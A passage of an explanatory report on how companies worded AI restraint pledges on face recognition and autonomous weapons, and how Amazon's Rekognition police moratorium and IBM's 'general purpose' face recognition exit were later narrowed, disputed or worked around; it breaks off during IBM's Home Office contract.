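# Narrowly worded AI restraint pledges and how companies later worked around, amended or dropped them

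## How the wording of a pledge sets its limits

A restraint pledge is a company's public promise not to sell, build or allow a particular AI product or use. An invented example is "We will not sell face recognition to police in our country," which resembles several pledges that large technology companies have made since 2018. Other pledges concern warfare, surveillance and weapons. Some companies later amended or deleted their pledges, and some did business that the public thought the pledges ruled out. Whether that business broke a pledge depends first on what the pledge's wording covered.

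Two waves of protest prompted most of these pledges. In 2018 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that analysed drone footage. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by the American privacy group EPIC. The second wave came after a white police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, in Minneapolis in May 2020. Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on their dealings with police over face recognition within one week that June.

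### Five dimensions of scope

The wording of a pledge determines which customers, places, products and uses it covers, and for how long. Changing a word in any of these parts changes what the company may still do.

The invented pledge names only "police" as the customer. The company could therefore still sell to border guards, prisons, the army and the intelligence services, which are not police in ordinary speech, though some of them arrest people. It could also sell to a contractor that runs searches for detectives and gives them the names. Replacing "police" with "government agencies" would cover the public bodies but not the contractor, whom the company could include by adding "or anyone acting for them". "Police departments" would be narrower than "police", because it suggests city and county forces and leaves unclear whether a national investigative bureau is covered.

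The words "in our country" limit the pledge to domestic police, so the company can still sell to any foreign police force, including those under the fewest legal checks. Without those words, the pledge would apply worldwide. The phrase also restricts only where the customer is, not where the software runs or whose faces are in the database.

A pledge limited to "face recognition" may not cover related software that detects a face without identifying the person, estimates someone's age, or tracks someone across cameras by their clothing. It also may not cover a general image-analysis service that customers use to build their own face-matching tools.

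The invented pledge does not specify a use, so it rules out searching for a lost child as well as tracking demonstrators. If the company adds "for mass surveillance" at the end, it may sell to any force that wants the software for individual investigations. The verb also limits the pledge. "Sell" refers to a transaction, so police who bought the software last year may keep using it, and a free trial is arguably not a sale. "Allow" would cover more, provided the company can see what its customers do.

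Readers most easily overlook when a pledge starts and ends. The invented pledge has no end date, so it sounds permanent, although the company has not promised that it is. A moratorium is a pause, either for a fixed time or until a stated event. In 2020, Amazon chose a one-year pause, and a term like that expires without any further decision. Microsoft tied its pledge to the passage of a national law, which might come soon or never, and somebody then has to judge whether a given law meets the condition. The starting point can also be uncertain, because "will not sell" refers to the future and may not cover existing contracts or their renewals.

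### Face matching and weapon autonomy

The scope of many pledges depends on two sets of technical terms. The first set describes face matching. One-to-one matching, which engineers often call verification, checks whether a face belongs to the person someone claims to be, as at a passport gate. One-to-many matching, often called identification, searches a database of faces to find out who a person is. *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (Route Fifty, 2018), an article on the testing programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the terms verification and identification.

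One-to-many face matching is more likely to produce a false match than one-to-one matching. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A passport gate makes one comparison per traveller, while a search through *N* faces makes *N*. If the errors are independent, the chance that the search produces at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*, or about 63 percent for a database of a million people. A company might therefore reasonably forbid one-to-many matching and permit one-to-one, but its pledge has to state the distinction, because "face recognition" can mean either.

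NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) also divides one-to-many searches into two types, which it calls investigation and identification. In an investigation search, the operator sets the score threshold at zero, so the software returns its best candidates, however weak the likeness, for a person to examine. In an identification search, the threshold is above zero and the software returns only faces whose scores pass it. A company that had promised not to help police "identify" people could argue that giving a detective a list of candidates is not identification.

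Live face recognition is one-to-many matching, which compares each face on a camera feed with many stored faces as people pass. A ban on "live" or "real-time" recognition still allows a detective to search with a stored photograph or a frame from yesterday's footage. Video is hard for the software because people are not posing and their faces are often small or badly lit. Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows* describes NIST tests in which even the more accurate algorithms identified people from around 60 to more than 99 percent of the time, depending on the footage and the algorithm.

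The other set of terms concerns weapons. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. A partially autonomous weapon may steer, track and time its shot, but a person has chosen the target. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition, and American debates often borrow the Pentagon's. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop. A company could therefore supply a supervised gun that picks its own targets if it had promised only to stay out of weapons "without human oversight", but not if it had ruled out autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them.

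Under a Pentagon directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank is too general. A July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a hard case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one.

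A weapon's category can also depend on how it is operated. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, can carry out a whole mission cycle on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Just Security therefore classes them as potentially autonomous weapons used in a semi-autonomous way. What a promise about "fully autonomous weapons" covers may thus depend on a military's procedures, which the company does not control and may not see. Much military AI is not a weapon. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapon systems, so software that summarises intelligence for a commander can contribute to an attack without meeting either definition.

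Readers need the directive's glossary to interpret its wording. The 2012 version referred to a "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 version dropped "human", but the deletion changed little because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. A pledge that takes its terms from a government document can change in meaning when the government edits that document. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

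### Where companies write their pledges

A company can make a pledge in a speech, a blog post, a letter to legislators, a page of principles, a usage policy or a contract. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the company's 2020 pledge at a *Washington Post* online event, and IBM's chief executive wrote to members of Congress. A company can withdraw statements like these without anyone's consent. It can also withdraw a page of principles, even if staff and customers come to treat it as settled policy. A new version of the page often replaces the old one at the same web address, so readers may need an archived copy to see what the company had promised on a given day.

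A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is a company's published rules on what customers may do with its AI. It has more legal force than a blog post because the terms of service can make it part of each customer's contract. An archived version of the commercial terms of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, required customers to comply with its usage policy and allowed Anthropic to update it. Anthropic has called the policy "a living document". Customers must follow the rules but cannot veto changes to them. Only the customer takes on this duty, and owes it to the company. Members of the public who rely on the policy are not parties to the contract and ordinarily have no say if the company relaxes a rule.

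Neither side can normally change a contract negotiated with a single customer on its own, but such a contract is also the document outsiders are least likely to see.

Companies have often stated which of their documents prevails in a conflict. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* take precedence over its general terms for the services they cover. Its *Usage Policy* has a section titled "Universal Usage Standards", but just above that heading the company reserves the right to sign contracts with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions" to their mission and legal authority, if it judges the safeguards adequate. Someone who reads only the public policy therefore cannot tell which rules apply to a particular agency. Under Anthropic's terms for customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft, the service-specific terms are those in effect on the day the order starts, so a later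 edit to the company's website would not by itself change them.

Government buyers also rank the documents in their contracts. The General Services Administration (2018), the US government's central purchasing agency, placed the schedule of supplies and services first and software licence agreements fourth in the order of precedence for its commercial contracts. In March 2026 the agency circulated a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would have counted as part of that schedule and overridden any conflicting policy of the contractor or the AI's supplier. The clause would have licensed the government to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", though vendors would not have had to retrain their models. The agency and a contractor could still have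 agreed on different licence terms for a single order.

After comments from industry, the agency proposed a narrower version in June that limits the licence to the work defined in the contract, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon in January 2026 to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If a contract contains those words and takes precedence over the vendor's usage policy, the policy restrains that customer no further than the law already does.

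### Four things that can happen afterwards

Suppose the company with the invented pledge later does business that dismays the people who applauded it. It may have acted within the wording, meaning that the text allowed something the public thought it forbade, such as selling to border guards. The company has then strictly kept its word, and critics can only object that the pledge ruled out little or that the company let people think it ruled out more.

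The company may instead have relied on an exception, which is a stated permission to set a rule aside for certain customers or uses. If the original pledge had included the words "except to find missing children", nobody could fairly call such a search a betrayal. An exception deserves more suspicion when the company grants it at its own discretion in a contract that outsiders cannot read, because the public then knows that the company may depart from its pledge but cannot check how far.

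Rewriting a pledge means changing or deleting its text, or adding an exception later, so that the company's later conduct no longer conflicts with it. Companies may change their minds, and one that announces the change and gives its reasons before signing the new contract has been open about it. A silent edit is worse. If the company signs and delivers first and edits the page a month later, its conduct during that month was still a breach. Rewriting a pledge can itself be called a broken promise. EPIC accused Google of this in February 2025, when Google replaced the principles it had adopted in 2018. Because the accusation concerns the withdrawal of the commitment, it would stand even if Google never built a weapon.

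A company breaches a pledge when it does something that the text in force at the time forbade, such as selling to a city police force while the invented pledge stood. A breach is the most serious of the four, and proving one requires the exact wording, its dates and evidence of what the company did. If a customer secretly passed the software to police, the customer may have broken the usage policy, and the company's fault depends on whether it looked for violations and acted on them.

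Critics often call conduct a "breach" when the pledge's wording allows it, partly because the public version of a pledge is shorter than the real one. Vanian's article contains both versions. In the body of the article, Smith says Microsoft "will not sell facial-recognition technology to police departments in the United States" until the country has a national law on the technology, grounded in human rights. In the headline, Microsoft is "barring police from using" its technology. The headline leaves out the country and the end condition, and it turns a promise about sales into one about use.

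Companies can defend narrow pledges on the grounds that they do not write the headlines and that an exact promise is more useful to a careful reader than a grand one. That defence is weaker if a company announces its pledge in the middle of a protest, knows that its audience has understood something broader, and does not correct the misunderstanding. One more line in the announcement could prevent much of the confusion. In the invented case, the line would be "This does not apply to border agencies or to police abroad."

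## Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition

On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced a pause on police use of its face recognition software, the same week IBM and Microsoft announced their own limits. Its 102-word blog post did not specify whether "police" included federal agents, border officers or forces abroad. About two weeks later Amazon added a narrower version to the service terms that bind its cloud customers. Amazon relied on that version in 2024, when reporters asked about an FBI project, and it was still in the terms in May 2026.

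### What Rekognition does

Rekognition is an image and video analysis service that Amazon sells through its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Matching faces is only one of its functions. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* has separate headings for label detection (naming the objects in a picture), content moderation, text detection and celebrity recognition, among other functions. Three other headings cover face functions. Facial analysis finds a face and estimates attributes such as age, face comparison measures how alike two faces are, and face search looks for a face in a stored collection.

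Each Rekognition function has its own API, a fixed form of request that a customer's program sends to Amazon's. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* gives the example of DetectLabels, an API that a program calls to find out whether a picture contains a car or a gun. It returns the names of objects with a confidence score for each, but nothing about people's faces. To get information about faces, the program must call a different API, and the customer's account needs a separate permission.

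Amazon promised only to keep police from using Rekognition's face matching, which is much narrower than a promise to keep them from using Rekognition at all. Customers can use object detection without any of the face functions, and AWS can withdraw functions individually. In March 2026, it announced that it would close two Rekognition features, for streaming video events and for moderating images in batches, to new customers from 30 April (AWS, 2026).

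### The announcement of 10 June 2020

Khalili's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech* quotes the company's sentence in full: "We're implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology." The wording is broad. It names no country, so it applies to police anywhere, whereas Microsoft's ban covered only American departments. It covers "use" and not just sales, which suggests that forces already paying for the service had to stop using it. It also doesn't distinguish between police purposes.

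Amazon made an exception for organisations "like" Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Marinus Analytics, which could keep using Rekognition to rescue trafficking victims or reunite missing children with their families. The first two are charities, and Marinus Analytics is a company whose software helps find trafficking victims.

In the rest of the post, Amazon said that it had long advocated stronger regulation and that Congress now seemed ready to act (Fortune, 2020). It hoped the pause "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", but did not make ending the pause conditional on those rules. More than six years later, on 25 September 2026, five members of Congress reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and to tie some federal grants to matching state bans, according to *Facial Recognition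 Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026).

Civil-liberties groups had pressed Amazon for two years before the announcement. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed in May 2018 that the company was selling face recognition to police. In a test the ACLU ran that July, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, disproportionately people of colour, with photographs of people who had been arrested. ACLU (2020) welcomed the pause but asked for a moratorium on all law enforcement use until the dangers "can be fully addressed". It also wanted Amazon to stop selling surveillance systems such as Ring, its home-camera brand.

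Evan Greer, deputy director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, called the pause a "public relations stunt" in a statement reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* (Thorbecke, 2020). Greer predicted that Amazon would spend the year improving its algorithms and then lobby for rules that let it profit from them.

Several people noticed at once how much the post left unclear. On 16 June, the California congressman Jimmy Gomez asked Amazon for details of how it would carry out the moratorium (*Rep Gomez Letter to Jeff Bezos*, 2020). Gizmodo Australia printed part of his list of questions, which asked whether Amazon would stop selling Rekognition to police departments during the pause, whether it would stop developing the system, whether the pause covered existing contracts, and whether it extended to federal bodies such as the Department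 of Homeland Security and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). VentureBeat (2020) had asked Amazon about federal agencies a few days earlier and received no comment. In July, the chairman of a House subcommittee asked for a commitment that Ring would also observe the moratorium (Oversight Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi Seeks Commitment from Ring on Facial Recognition Moratorium*, 2020).

### The narrower wording in the service terms

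Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the AWS service terms in the Wayback Machine. The copy from 24 June 2020, two weeks after the announcement, did not mention the moratorium. Copies from 26 June onwards included it but limited it to criminal investigations, a restriction that was not in Amazon's blog post.

In AWS's terms of 11 May 2026, the clause, now numbered 50.9.1, applies the moratorium to "use of Amazon Rekognition's face comparison feature by police departments", and only "in connection with criminal investigations". A second sentence exempts use "to help identify or locate missing persons". The August 2025 terms had identical wording (AWS, 2025). AWS has revised the terms since May. ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of companies' terms, logged a change on 20 August 2026, but it concerned generative AI.

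Each phrase in the clause makes the pause narrower than the one Amazon announced. The announcement covered "facial recognition technology", but the clause covers only face comparison, so facial analysis is outside the pause. Face search is less clear. AWS defines face comparison as software that detects similarities between faces in different images and estimates how likely it is that they show the same person. A search repeats that comparison, so the clause probably covers it, but AWS lists search under a separate heading. The clause also replaces "police" with "police departments". Its limit to criminal investigations would let a department use face comparison to check its own staff at the door.

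Amazon's blog post limited the missing-person exemption to certain organisations, none of them police. The terms instead base the exemption on the purpose of the use, so police departments may also rely on it.

Section 50.8, just above the moratorium clause, sets rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. AWS defines such an agency as a government entity whose main purpose is "criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution". A trained person must independently examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match in a way that could affect civil liberties. Sustained surveillance of one person requires an independent review, such as a warrant, except in emergencies. The agency must also ensure its staff are trained and publish a description of how it uses face recognition.

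The section 50.8 rules would cover almost nothing if the moratorium applied to every law enforcement agency, since only missing-person cases would remain. Lawyers also tend to assume that different terms in neighbouring clauses have different meanings. Both points favour reading "police departments" as the smaller group, which would leave some agencies free to match faces under those rules. But the mismatch may be unintentional. Amazon wrote in its 2022 proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, that it had overhauled its law enforcement terms in early 2020, before the moratorium existed. It may have added the new clause without harmonising it with the old ones, though it has had six years since then to do so.

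Amazon disclosed the narrow version to shareholders in that same proxy statement, in nearly the same words as the terms. But few people who read about the pause in June 2020 would have then checked a contract that now has more than fifty sections.

### Five customers under both texts

The difference between the two versions is easiest to see through examples. Each hypothetical customer below wants to use Rekognition to match a face against stored photographs.

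| Customer and purpose | Announcement of June 2020 | Service terms |
|---|---|---|
| County sheriff seeking a robbery suspect | Bars it | Probably bar it |
| FBI seeking the same suspect | Leaves it unclear | Probably allow it, under the section 50.8 rules |
| Immigration agency seeking someone to deport | Leaves it unclear | Allow it |
| Private security firm looking for known shoplifters | Allows it | Allow it |
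| City police seeking a missing child | Appears to bar it | Allow it |

Sheriff's deputies are police in the ordinary sense of the word, so the announcement covers them. A lawyer could argue that it doesn't, because a sheriff's office is not strictly a "police department". That reading fits the clause's purpose less well, since sheriffs investigate the same crimes as city police and are the main force in many counties.

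The two texts differ most over the FBI. "Police department" is an odd name for a national bureau, and the FBI exactly fits the definition of a law enforcement agency in section 50.8. In that section, AWS also links to an FBI statement as a model of the public disclosure it requires, though the link does not show that the FBI uses Rekognition. Many readers of the blog post would have assumed that the pause included the FBI, because it investigates crimes and arrests people.

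The clause does not cover an immigration agency looking for someone to deport, for two separate reasons. The agency is not a police department, and deportation is ordinarily a civil matter. If the same agency were investigating a smuggling ring, only the first reason would apply. Amazon knew about this kind of customer well before 2020, since it met ICE in 2018 to discuss Rekognition, according to ITPro's *Details emerge of Amazon's facial recognition deal with US immigration service*. The meeting does not show that ICE uses Rekognition today. The agency's Mobile Fortify app relies on technology from the Japanese company NEC, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reported in January 2026.

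Both texts allow the security firm to use Rekognition when it works for shops. If it starts running searches for detectives and passing on the names, the announcement's phrase "police use" arguably covers this, while the terms restrict only use "by police departments". In the missing-child case, the terms are more permissive for a reason few would object to. But police also investigate a kidnapping as a crime, and nothing in the exemption stops them from using what they learn in the search to build a case against a suspect.

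### The extension of May 2021

The one-year moratorium was due to end in June 2021, but on 18 May Amazon extended it "until further notice", as Reuters put it in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Amazon gave no explanation, according to Computer Weekly. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU said the threats from police face recognition were "identical" to those of a year before (ACLU, 2021). The ACLU applauded the extension and called on the Biden administration and legislatures to go further.

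Amazon deserves some credit for the extension, because it had promised only one year and could have let the pause lapse without breaking its word, roughly as Greer's forecast implied it would. But it set no condition for ending the extension, such as a federal law or an accuracy test, so outsiders can't tell when it would end. It is also hard to judge how much business Amazon gave up. Most police departments buy face recognition from lesser-known firms, as The Independent pointed out at the time, and those firms had made no such promise.

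### Project Tyr

In January 2024 FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the department had added an FBI project called "Amazon Rekognition - AWS - Project Tyr" to its public inventory of AI systems. The department listed the project at the "initiation" stage and said the FBI planned to customise Rekognition to find lawfully acquired images and videos containing "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information".

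Rekognition can find nudity and weapons without matching faces. "Other identifying information" is vaguer and might mean a tattoo, a number plate or a face. The department did not define the phrase and did not mention face recognition in the entry.

The inventory also describes the software as "purchased pre-built from a third-party". This appears to be a stock phrase for anything bought off the shelf, since the department also used it for Lilt, a commercial translation tool, and for a project with Amazon's translation service. The third party may therefore have been Amazon itself rather than a reseller. The department planned to settle details such as the source of the training data "in collaboration with AWS". Buying through a reseller would not have exempted the FBI from the moratorium, because the clause restricts use, regardless of who sold the software.

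A day after FedScoop published its story, Amazon told the outlet in a statement that it had imposed a moratorium on police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false". Amazon also said that Rekognition had many features that do not involve faces, and that nothing in the department's disclosure indicated that the FBI was violating the moratorium.

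Amazon could defend the FBI's use of Rekognition in two ways, but its statement clearly supports only the first. The first defence is that the FBI was using functions the moratorium did not cover, such as object detection. The second is that the moratorium covered only police departments, so the FBI was free to match faces. Amazon wrote that the FBI was not "violating" the moratorium and so seemed to accept that the FBI could violate it, which weakens the second defence. But Amazon also repeated the words "police departments", which left that defence available.

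Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies like the FBI, whether it had restricted the FBI's access to the face functions, and whether state or local police could use them through the FBI. Amazon repeated its statement and referred to its service terms. The FBI declined to comment. The Justice Department had already told FedScoop about a new board to oversee its use of AI, but did not address what limits the FBI had set or how far it could use face recognition.

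No published evidence shows that the FBI matched faces under Project Tyr. According to FedScoop, NextGov reported in 2019 that the bureau had begun piloting Rekognition's face matching on surveillance video in 2018. The FBI appears to have objected to some of the coverage of that pilot in a document that is mostly redacted, and the Justice Department did not answer when FedScoop asked whether the two projects were connected. Even if the pilot happened as NextGov described, it began two years before the moratorium. Based on the public evidence, Amazon's conduct in 2024 was within the moratorium's wording. Proving a breach would require showing both that the FBI compared faces under Project Tyr and that "police departments" includes the FBI.

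Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, disagreed. He told FedScoop that Amazon had committed to "not providing a face recognition product to law enforcement", and that any supply of Rekognition to the department would raise serious questions about deception. This overstates the pledge, since Amazon had written "police" and not "law enforcement", and supplying object detection would not contradict either text. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future made the better argument, that companies like Amazon "can decide the barriers of what their word means". VentureBeat had asked in June 2020 whether the pledge covered federal agencies, and a plain yes or no from Amazon then would have prevented most of the dispute four years later.

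### Later customers and allegations

The Justice Department's *AI Inventory* listed 241 entries in 2024 and 315 in 2025. The 2024 edition noted that the department had withheld some information as sensitive to law enforcement, so an agency may use a product that the list omits. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that the FBI's listed uses rose from 19 to 50 between the two editions, and that some involved face recognition.

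The 2025 inventory listed Rekognition under a different agency, the US Marshals Service, which guards federal courts, transports prisoners and hunts fugitives. According to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, the Marshals planned to use Rekognition to index the faces in Capture, their prisoner records system, and to check each new prisoner's face against the index for an existing record. The project was not yet in operation. The Justice Department had classed it as "high-impact" but left the sections on risk management blank. AWS did not comment when FedScoop asked about the moratorium.

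This case is harder to reconcile with the moratorium's wording than Project Tyr, because the planned use is plainly one-to-many face matching and Amazon could not defend it as object detection. Amazon would have to argue that the Marshals are not a police department, or that sorting out duplicate records at a jail is not a criminal investigation. Both arguments are reasonable. If the second is right, the section 50.8 rules on training and public disclosure would not apply either, because they too cover only criminal investigations. A federal law enforcement agency could then run faces through Rekognition with fewer contractual safeguards than detectives had to follow before the pause.

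The only public accusation of an outright breach comes from Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee who is suing the company in Britain. He claims that it sold Rekognition to UK law enforcement despite the moratorium. Amazon says it has kept the moratorium worldwide and does not let police use face comparison, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*, published in June 2024. To prove a breach, Forrest would have to show that UK forces used face comparison in criminal investigations, because the moratorium allows Amazon to sell them Rekognition's other functions.

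Neither text covers military use. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers early in the Gaza war to use Rekognition. The military reportedly used the service to identify hostages and people it suspected of terrorism. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* quotes an AWS spokesperson telling the *Guardian* that the company has no "visibility" into the workloads customers run in its cloud.

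Amazon told its shareholders in 2022 that AWS would suspend or cut off any customer it found violating the Rekognition terms. But whether the police moratorium applies depends on the customer's purpose, and the same comparison of two faces could be part of a murder inquiry, a missing-person search or a staff check. If AWS cannot see what its customers are doing, it has to rely on the police department to say which it is.

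## IBM's withdrawal from "general purpose" face recognition

On 8 June 2020, two days before Amazon announced its moratorium, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress about racial justice. One sentence of the letter said that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition software, and much of the press reported this as the company's exit from the business. Three years later IBM signed a contract with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, for a system that would match faces for immigration officials and eventually for the police. IBM replied to critics that it had given up only "general purpose" face recognition, which it had not defined.

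### The letter to Congress

Most of the letter, which the commentary *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints in full, is about police misconduct law and job training. On technology, Krishna wrote, "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." In the next sentence, he wrote that IBM "firmly opposes and will not condone uses of any technology", including other vendors' face recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic human rights, or any purpose that conflicts with IBM's principles.

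The sentence about products is not limited to particular customers or countries, so it applies to a supermarket in Spain as much as to a police department in Ohio. That makes it broader than Amazon's pledge or Microsoft's. But it is in the present tense, and Krishna described what IBM had stopped selling without promising that IBM would never sell it again. The words "general purpose" and "IBM" also narrow the product, and "IBM" may exclude software that IBM installs but another company wrote.

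The sentence about uses is much broader because it covers any technology from any vendor, but it rules out only conduct that few sellers would admit to supporting. Krishna did not promise to stop selling to the police. He called for a "national dialogue" on "whether and how" American police should use face recognition, and wrote that AI could help them keep citizens safe.

### How the press reported it

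The headlines left out "general purpose". Axios published *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020), and Reuters published *IBM exits facial recognition business, calls for police reform* (2020). Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called it the boldest move yet by a big technology firm. The trade publication Biometric Update was more careful, reporting in *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement* that IBM was "mostly exiting".

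The broad version of the pledge came from IBM, which told several reporters more than its letter contained. The company told The Verge that it would also stop developing and researching the technology (Peters, 2020, *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*). It also emailed Quartz, and the resulting article, *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program* (Rivero, 2020), reported that IBM was no longer researching, developing, marketing or selling face recognition tools "to any client" and was not using them itself. An unnamed source told Reuters that IBM had stopped selling such products through a programming interface "or any other form", which seems to include custom systems.

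These are paraphrases, and IBM may have used "general purpose" each time and reporters left it out. Still, readers who thought IBM was leaving face recognition completely had better grounds for believing so than a misleading headline.

IBM gave up little by withdrawing. Its face recognition business had not brought in significant revenue, according to a CNBC report cited by Reuters. Rivero found that IBM had removed its "Detect Faces" tool from its public programming interface in September 2019, nine months before the letter. The product also had a poor reputation. Meyer quotes 2018 research by Joy Buolamwini, which found that IBM's system had an error rate of 0.3 percent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. IBM told Axios that it would keep supporting existing clients as needed.

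### What "general purpose" might mean

Privacy International, a British campaign group, noticed the qualifier within days. In *IBM (not) ending facial recognition*, it asked whether IBM would still consider selling face recognition in "customised products". On 25 June the European digital rights network EDRi sent IBM fifteen questions, including how it defined "general purpose", which contracts it would end and whether the decision applied outside the United States. IBM's chief privacy officer sent a one-page reply on 8 July that answered none of the questions, according to EDRi's *IBM's facial recognition*.

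The phrase "general purpose", which robot makers later used in their own pledge, has at least two natural meanings here. It may describe how a company sells the software, in which case a general purpose product is one that any customer can buy off the shelf and use as it likes, such as the tool IBM removed in 2019. A system that IBM builds to order for one buyer would then fall outside the phrase, even if it matches faces in the same way.

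Alternatively, "general purpose" may describe what the software can do. The term would then cover software with many uses, including a custom system whose single owner uses it for enough different jobs, but not software that only unlocks a phone.

Seven months before Krishna's letter, IBM plainly regarded a police search for a suspect as different from mass surveillance. In its November 2019 policy paper, *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, IBM distinguished face detection, one-to-one authentication and one-to-many "facial matching", and wrote that facial matching could help investigators find suspects more quickly. It opposed blanket bans and asked that police publish regular reports on their use of the technology and have people check its results. It also declared mass surveillance and racial profiling off-limits, in terms close to those of Krishna's letter.

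The paper also shows that IBM had precise terms available. Krishna could have written that IBM no longer offered one-to-many matching, or that it no longer offered any face recognition, and either statement would have been easier to check.

### The September 2020 statement

IBM singled out one-to-many matching three months later, in a letter of 11 September to the US Department of Commerce, which was reviewing its export rules. In the letter, quoted in DT Next's *IBM calls for limiting export of facial recognition software*, IBM called it the type of face recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance", racial profiling or other human rights violations. Christopher Padilla, an IBM vice president, told Reuters that the government should focus on systems that could pick dissidents out of a crowd, not those that unlock an iPhone or let someone board a plane.

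IBM wanted controls on both the high-resolution cameras that collect the images and the software that matches them against a database, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder. It proposed the strictest limits for countries with poor recent human rights records (Ventas de Seguridad, *IBM calls for regulation to control exports of facial recognition technology*). IBM did not promise to stop selling one-to-many matching. In the same letter, it repeated that it no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition (Digital Watch, *IBM advocates for US to limit facial recognition exports*), but again did not explain how that category related to one-to-many matching.

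### The Home Office contract

The Home Office runs Britain's immigration and passport services and oversees policing in England and Wales. On 1 April 2022 it invited bids for a "Biometrics Matcher Platform", a central system for comparing fingerprints and faces with those in government databases. *Biometrics Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2022) gives an estimated cost of £49.8 million. Two companies bid. IBM won and signed the contract on 28 June 2023, according to the award notice the Home Office (2023) published that July.

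The notice gave the value as £65.6 million excluding tax. Four days later the Home Office (2023) corrected this to £54.7 million because the first figure had included value-added tax. The lower sum covers an initial five-year term, to 27 June 2028, and three optional one-year extensions, according to BidStats' *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023).

The Home Office divided the work into five stages. Faces come in only at the third.

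| Stage | Planned work | Face matching for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take over the existing platform from the previous supplier, including police searches that compare crime-scene finger marks with stored prints | Nobody |
| 2 | Add the remaining police fingerprint searches and retire the old matching algorithm of IDENT1, the national police fingerprint system | Nobody |
| 3 | Move the immigration collection onto new fingerprint and face algorithms, replacing those of the Immigration and Asylum Biometric System (IABS) | Immigration officials |
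| 4 | Move the collections for passports, the EU Settlement Scheme and the future border system | Passport and border officials |
| 5 | "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case" | Police and other law enforcement |

The Home Office had already listed the police stage in the 2022 tender, in the same words, and had described stage 3 as "an enabler for Strategic Facial Matching for Law Enforcement". IBM therefore knew when it bid that the contract led to police face matching.

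IBM may not have written the software that compares the faces. The Home Office described the platform and the matching algorithms as "two distinct parts" of the project in a notice reproduced in Tussell's *Home Office Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services*. Under the contract, the supplier hosts the system, writes the rules for handling each search and integrates the "matching engine software". According to Biometric Update's *Home Office plans to invest 6.4m to provide police with facial recognition*, the Home Office sought a police face-matching engine in 2017 under a separate contract worth about £4.6 million, and required it to connect to the platform then in use. The 2023 award notice does not identify who made the face-matching algorithm.

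### IBM's defence and its critics

The contract drew wide attention at the end of August 2023, when Mark Wilding reported on it for Liberty Investigates and The Verge in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. IBM's spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, told Wilding that the company no longer offered general purpose face recognition and, "consistent with our 2020 commitment", did not support its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He said the platform helped police and immigration services identify suspects from fingerprints and photographs. It could not accept video, which a system would typically need to find a face in a crowd.

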